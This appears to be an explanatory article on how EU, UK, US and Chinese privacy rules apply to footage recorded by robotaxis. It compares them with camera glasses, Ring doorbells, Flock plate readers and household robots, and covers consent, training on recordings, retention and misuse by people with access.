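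If Article 88bis only confirms that training is a legitimate purpose, as Cornelißen reads it, it settles the easiest part of the test, and companies would still have to show why they need unblurred faces or 15 years of storage. If courts read it as settling the whole test, as noyb does, even the weakest uses in the table above would become lawful. Cornelißen's reading fits the structure of the law better, since the legal ground that Article 88bis refers to already contains the balancing test, but companies would probably argue for noyb's.

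If a company found sensitive data that had ended up in its training set by accident, the Council's text would also require it to delete the data or, if that was impossible, keep it out of the model's output. This rule is awkward to apply to street video, because finding every clip that reveals someone's health or religion would mean analysing the footage for those things, which MOIA promises not to do.

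Two other changes could affect bystanders. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that data which could identify someone would not necessarily count as personal. A company might then have argued that the GDPR did not apply to an archive it could not search. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council kept the existing definition but added an article under which data stripped of direct identifiers is not personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people in it. The Council also wants to make it easier for companies to refuse excessive requests for data. An early dispute might be over whether a resident who sent Waymo 80 forms in a month had made excessive requests.

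None of this is law yet. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the European Parliament has received more than 1,000 proposed amendments. Cornelißen expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and it can negotiate with the Council only after that. The Council would keep the consent rule for devices, and its list of exceptions does not include training. A carmaker would therefore still have to ask an owner before taking clips from the car for training, even under the new article.

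### Customers come first in the United States

American law generally allows anyone, including a robotaxi company, to film what is visible from a public street. Most limits concern what a company does with the recordings.

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) is among the strongest state privacy laws. It lets people ask a business to show them, correct or delete their personal information, and to stop selling it or sharing it for advertising. Waymo's riders in California have these rights, although the law makes exceptions to deletion. The right to opt out of sale and sharing does not stop Waymo itself from training on cabin video, whereas a rider in Germany can object to such training.

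A pedestrian in California would find it harder to exercise privacy rights over street footage. Waymo lists cabin video and sound recorded during support calls among the personal information it collects under the CCPA, but not street video. She could argue that a picture of her face is personal information whether or not Waymo lists it. Waymo would still have to find her in the footage, and the CCPA does not require a business to link data to a person if it doesn't normally keep the data that way. Waymo's form for street footage is only for people in the UK.

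She also can't sue Waymo for ignoring her request, because the Act allows private lawsuits only over certain data breaches. Enforcement depends on the state, which has so far pursued carmakers over their customers' privacy. In March 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency fined Honda $632,500, partly for demanding too much personal information from people who wanted to opt out. The state's 2026 settlement with GM concerned the sale of drivers' data, and neither case dealt with street video.

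Illinois gives bystanders a stronger right, but only against face recognition. Under its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, a company needs written permission before it scans the shape of someone's face, and people can sue for violations. The law does not cover filming a pedestrian, but it could cover running face recognition software on the footage.

The US Driver Privacy Act of 2015 offers narrower protection. It gives a car's owner or lessee control over the data in its event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of readings such as speed and braking around a crash. The act doesn't protect robotaxi passengers, because the company owns the car.

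### Cities that cannot regulate the cars

City councils in Tennessee and Texas have limited power to help residents who object to self-driving cars. Tennessee's legislature barred local governments from regulating the cars in 2017, according to the Nashville Scene, so Nashville could not stop Waymo from launching there. The city can still fine the cars for traffic offences, and soon after the launch in April 2026 it had received more than 50 complaints about them. Texas also passed a similar law in 2017, which limits what Houston can do about cars that park for days on residential streets.

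There is a reasonable case for leaving these rules to the state. A company can't easily redesign its sensors and software for every city, and a council might use privacy as an excuse to protect local taxi firms. But the bar on local rules also excludes the level of government closest to the people on the street. A city council could otherwise have considered a modest rule, such as a time limit on recording by parked cars. Waymo says it considers local regulations when it chooses new cities, but that leaves the decision with the company.

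### Limits on recording and limits on use

European privacy rules apply as soon as a camera captures an identifiable person. They have little practical effect on a moving car until it saves the image, because the software must see the road. When a car is parked, they can restrict recording itself, as Tesla's changes in the Netherlands showed. In the United States, the rules on data collection mainly protect drivers, such as the order that requires GM to get drivers' consent before gathering data from their cars.

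| | EU and UK | California |
|---|---|---|
| **Bystander** | Can request a copy or erasure, or object to use, if she can say where and when | Has no clear way to find street footage of herself |
| **Passenger** | Can request cabin video and object to its use in training | Can request or delete data, and opt out of its sale |
| **Owner** | Can request data and send it elsewhere; in the EU, can also refuse to let the maker read clips from the car | Can request or delete data, and opt out of its sale |

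No rule in either column gives a bystander a way to avoid the camera. China comes closest, by requiring carmakers that lack consent to obscure faces before images leave the car. A European regulator could demand the same under the data minimisation principle, at least for clips that companies use to train object detectors, without waiting for the Digital Omnibus.

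## Do other AI products that record all the time raise the same problem?

Pedestrians pass other cameras besides those on robotaxis. Camera glasses, such as Meta's Ray-Ban and Oakley models, look like ordinary eyewear and film what the wearer sees. Amazon's Ring sells video doorbells and home security cameras. Flock Safety, an American company, supplies police forces, local governments and private customers with cameras that read licence plates. Developers of household robots collect video of people doing chores to train machines to do them. The same five questions apply to each of these products and to self-driving cars.

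| Product | Do the cameras have to run all the time? | What leaves the device? | Does training use it? | Who pays? | Can a bystander tell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | Yes, while driving | Selected clips; far more from survey cars | Yes | Passengers, owners and carmakers | Often that the car has cameras, but not what it saves |
| Camera glasses | No | Whatever the wearer shares | Taking pictures doesn't require it | The wearer | Only by noticing a small light |
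| Ring cameras | No, only when someone is near | Customers' videos | Yes, at first without proper consent, according to the FTC | The householder | That there is a camera, but not whether it recognises faces |
| Flock's plate readers | Yes, to catch every vehicle | A record of each vehicle | Yes, under 1% of images | Police, local governments and private customers | That there is a camera, but not who searches its records |
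| Household robots | Yes, while moving | Videos that paid people record | Yes | Robot developers pay the recorders | People in the room can see the recorder's camera |

### Camera glasses

Camera glasses don't need the camera to work as glasses, so the wearer decides when to film. Bystanders can easily miss when filming starts, because the wearer gives a quiet voice command or touches the frame instead of raising a phone. Klosowski (2026) points out in *Think Twice Before Buying or Using Meta’s Ray-Bans* that camera glasses moved out of their niche within a year. Ray-Ban Meta glasses have sold more than two million pairs.

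In *Mind the Gap*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how far wearers and bystanders disagree about wearable AI products that record. They surveyed 525 people in mainland China. The 232 wearers were current or potential users from enthusiast groups and brand forums, and the 293 bystanders came from university mailing lists. Everyone considered six scenes: a street, a shopping mall, a meeting room, a hospital, a private party and a gym. Bystanders rated how much they wanted five kinds of information, such as the purpose of a recording, and five protections, such as face blurring. Wearers rated how willing they were to provide each one.

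Wearers found recording reasonable in every scene, with ratings on a seven-point scale ranging from 5.92 on a street with travel companions to 4.17 among strangers in a gym. Bystanders were more concerned than wearers, averaging 5.07 against 4.59. Across all the scenes, the groups differed clearly on two of the ten items, the sharing of recordings and consent before filming. The gaps were widest in the gym, at 1.04 points for sharing and 0.81 for consent. Depending on the scene, 65% to 90% of bystanders said they would do something about being filmed, most often by avoiding the camera.

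The participants were responding to imagined scenes, and over 80% of them had degrees. Enthusiasts and people on university mailing lists may also differ in ways unrelated to wearing the glasses. The average difference in concern was modest, at about half a point. The survey gives stronger evidence that the glasses' recording light doesn't work well enough, a point on which both groups agreed. Only 41.3% of bystanders and 35.3% of wearers considered it sufficient, and majorities of both wanted a sound as well.

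In a second study, ten researchers or designers, each paired with an experienced user, assessed 12 privacy tools. Every approach had a drawback. Conspicuous signals interrupt conversations, gestures for refusing put the burden on bystanders, automatic blurring takes decisions away from people, and tracing recordings back to their makers requires people to identify themselves. Wang and colleagues recommend matching the protection to the place, with simple signals in public spaces and automatic protection in sensitive ones. A self-driving car is well suited to this because it tracks its precise location. For example, it could blur everything it saves outside a clinic without any pedestrian having to ask.

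Meta's glasses also came close to recognising the people they film. In June 2026 WIRED reported that the glasses' app had contained inactive face-recognition code, called NameTag, since as early as January (Horne, 2026, *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*). The code would have turned a face into a numerical signature and compared it with profiles stored on the phone, without notifying the person filmed (SmarterArticles, 2026, *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses*). Meta described the feature as exploratory. Days later it removed the code (Quintin and Alajaji, 2026, *VICTORY*, EFF).

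### Doorbell cameras

A video doorbell only needs to record when someone approaches or presses the button. Ring's problem was who could watch the recordings afterward. In 2023 the FTC charged the company with letting any employee or contractor watch customers' private videos. Over several months, one employee viewed thousands of recordings from female customers' cameras in rooms such as bedrooms and bathrooms, until a colleague found out. Ring could not tell how many others had done the same because it had not monitored who watched which videos. Former Tesla staff described a similar weakness at Tesla.

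Ring also trained algorithms on customers' videos. Its terms claimed a right to use recordings for "product improvement and development", but the FTC said Ring had buried this and did not adequately inform customers or get their consent until January 2018. Waymo's privacy policy also gives product improvement as a reason for keeping data. The Ring case suggests that relying on such a phrase to train on private video is risky, although a settlement sets no precedent.

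The settlement required Ring to pay $5.8 million and to delete the videos and facial data it had obtained before 2018. Ring also had to delete models and algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed. A similar order could harm a self-driving company far more than a fine, because its driving model is its main product. The FTC sent Ring's customers 117,044 refunds worth more than $5.6 million, or about $48 each. The refunds did not cover visitors whom the cameras had filmed.

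Newer lawsuits over Ring's Familiar Faces feature centre on visitors. The feature can tell an owner "Dad is at the door" instead of "someone is at the door". It can store the facial data of anyone who comes into view, according to Hale's *Ring has been collecting visitor's facial biometrics without consent* (2026). Amazon has said that it encrypts this data, does not share it, and deletes unrecognised faces after 30 days, according to Ferra.ru's *На Amazon подали в суд за распознавание лиц в дверных звонках Ring* (2026).

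By October 2026, Amazon faced one proposed class action over features that scan faces and Google faced two, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026). Both companies had switched the features off in Illinois, where the law requires permission for face scans. Tesla likewise obscures bystanders' faces in China, where the rules require it.

### Licence-plate readers

Flock's cameras run constantly because nobody knows in advance which vehicle police will want to find. They record the plate, colour, make and model of every passing vehicle, and police usually search the records without a warrant, according to 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI*. Stanley (2025) explains in *I’m Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), that police departments can also open their records to departments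 across the country. By contrast, a detective who wants Waymo's footage has to send the company a legal demand.

Flock Safety is more specific than Waymo or Tesla about deletion. Its *License Plate Reader Policy* (2025) sets a default retention limit of 30 days, which customers can change. A commuter who drives past one camera twice on each of 20 working days would still have about 40 records on file. But according to the policy, Flock trains on fewer than 1% of its images, after removing metadata and identifying information. This shows that a company can keep improving recognition software while deleting most of its recordings within a month, though a car company may need more data because driving is much harder than reading a plate.

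The images used for training can still show people. Using material that Flock accidentally exposed, 404 Media found that the company hired workers in the Philippines to label footage of people and vehicles in the United States.

The 30-day limit also doesn't necessarily apply to training data. A contract published by the City of Everett, in Washington state, gives Flock a perpetual right to use anonymised data, including for machine learning. In Flock's standard terms of February 2026, Stanley found a perpetual right to use customer data to "support and improve" its services, and noticed that an earlier promise not to sell the data was gone. That August, Flock added an explicit promise not to sell customer data and said it never had, according to a post by its chief legal officer in *Building on Trust* (Haley, 2026). Customers who read the deletion period but not the licence could easily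 misjudge how long Flock can use their data.

### Household robots

Like a self-driving car, a robot that moves around a home needs to see to avoid hitting people. Its developers also need examples of skilled hands at work, which the internet doesn't supply. In *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores*, Komando (2026) reports that a staffing app now pays people to wear a camera while they do chores. Hadid (2026) reported for NPR, in *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India*, that people across India are also earning money this way.

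These recorders know when the camera is on and receive money for the footage. Relatives and visitors who walk through the kitchen are bystanders, but the recorder can warn them or stop filming. Developers of driving software could not buy all their footage this way, because the events they need most are so rare. If washing a plate takes two minutes, 1,000 recordings of it take:

1,000 × 2 minutes ≈ 33 hours

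Finding as many examples of a road event that happens once in a million miles takes about 40 million hours of driving, by the earlier estimate. Paying people to record therefore suits everyday actions better than rare events, whether on the road or in the kitchen. Robot developers will eventually want rare events too, such as a toddler grabbing the robot's arm, and the cheapest way to record them would be with robots in customers' homes. The robots' makers would then have to decide, as Tesla does, which clips to collect and whose permission to ask.

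Ring's Rover Cam and Drone Cam are camera robots that patrol a house while the owner is out, according to *Ring quietly launches robots to secure your smart home* (Henderson, 2026). Unlike self-driving cars, these robots are made for filming.

### What is different about cars

A driverless car cannot drive safely with its cameras covered, whereas a gym can ban camera glasses, a householder can switch off face recognition and a council can take down a plate reader without making anyone less safe on the road.

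The sound alert that bystanders wanted for glasses would be of little use on a car that records continuously, because it would sound constantly. If it sounded only when the car saved a clip, the warning would come too late, since the car's buffer would already hold the preceding seconds.

People on the street also have fewer ways to refuse being recorded. A doorbell films one path and a plate reader one stretch of road, while robotaxis can go almost anywhere in their service area. At the Waymo fleet's average of about 137 miles a day per car, the 50 cars in Nashville would drive nearly 7,000 miles a day, counting repeat trips on the same streets. Fifty plate readers would record only 50 places, though they would miss far less at each one.

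Cities have more power over plate readers than over robotaxis because they are often the customers. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) reports that Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group, counts 214 cities and counties that have dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026. *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (Curl, 2026) reports that Los Angeles police also dropped their contract that summer. Flock says it gains about ten city partnerships for each one it loses, but the cancellations show that a council can act on its residents' objections. Pflugerville, Texas, also left Flock, but state law limits what it could do about robotaxis, and it would have no contract with Waymo to cancel.

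A fleet's recordings also belong to a single company. Suppose, as a made-up figure, that one front door in ten has a doorbell that recognises faces. A courier with 150 stops a day would pass 15 of them, but if each household can search only its own camera, nobody has a full record of her route. If one company's robotaxis filmed her 15 times, that company could have every clip the cars saved. Flock's network also combines records from many cameras, and those records are easier to search by vehicle than Waymo's are known to be. But Flock's customers formally own their data and decide whether to share it, whereas Waymo makes that decision itself, subject to the law.

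### How uses widen

Companies can find new uses for a camera without replacing it. Meta added recognition code to an app that people already had, Ring taught its doorbells to recognise faces, and police can now search Flock's cameras for people and keywords as well as plates. A self-driving company could likewise run new software on old footage without any change a pedestrian could see.

Access to recordings can also widen over time. Flock first sold its cameras to residents of gated communities and later to police, according to Techdirt, which is sharply critical of the company. Stanley reports that by May 2025 local officers were running national searches for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Ring's Neighbours service reached the UK in October 2026, and *When neighbourhood watch becomes a biometric surveillance network* (Sampson, 2026) asks whether community watch groups could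 become extensions of police surveillance. Police have already used robotaxi footage that was recorded for engineering.

Some people with lawful access to plate-reader data misuse it. *Officers accused of turning Flock network into a women-stalking tool* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reports that at least 50 American officers have been accused of or charged with using plate readers to track women they knew. The Institute for Justice, an American legal advocacy group, lists more than 100 incidents of plate-reader abuse, including stalking and wrongful stops, in *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Ingraham, 2026). Neither count gives the total number of searches, so we can't tell from them how common abuse is.

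Flock logs the user, time and stated purpose of each search, which Ring failed to do for its staff. These logs help investigators after the event, but they did not stop these officers. Deleting a record prevents anyone from misusing it later.

Companies have also reversed course. Meta removed its code, and Ring ended a partnership with Flock after a backlash against its Super Bowl advertisement. Journalists could examine Meta's app because it was on people's phones. But if a self-driving company started searching its archive for faces, it would do so on its own servers, where outsiders could not see the software unless a regulator, a court or an employee revealed it.
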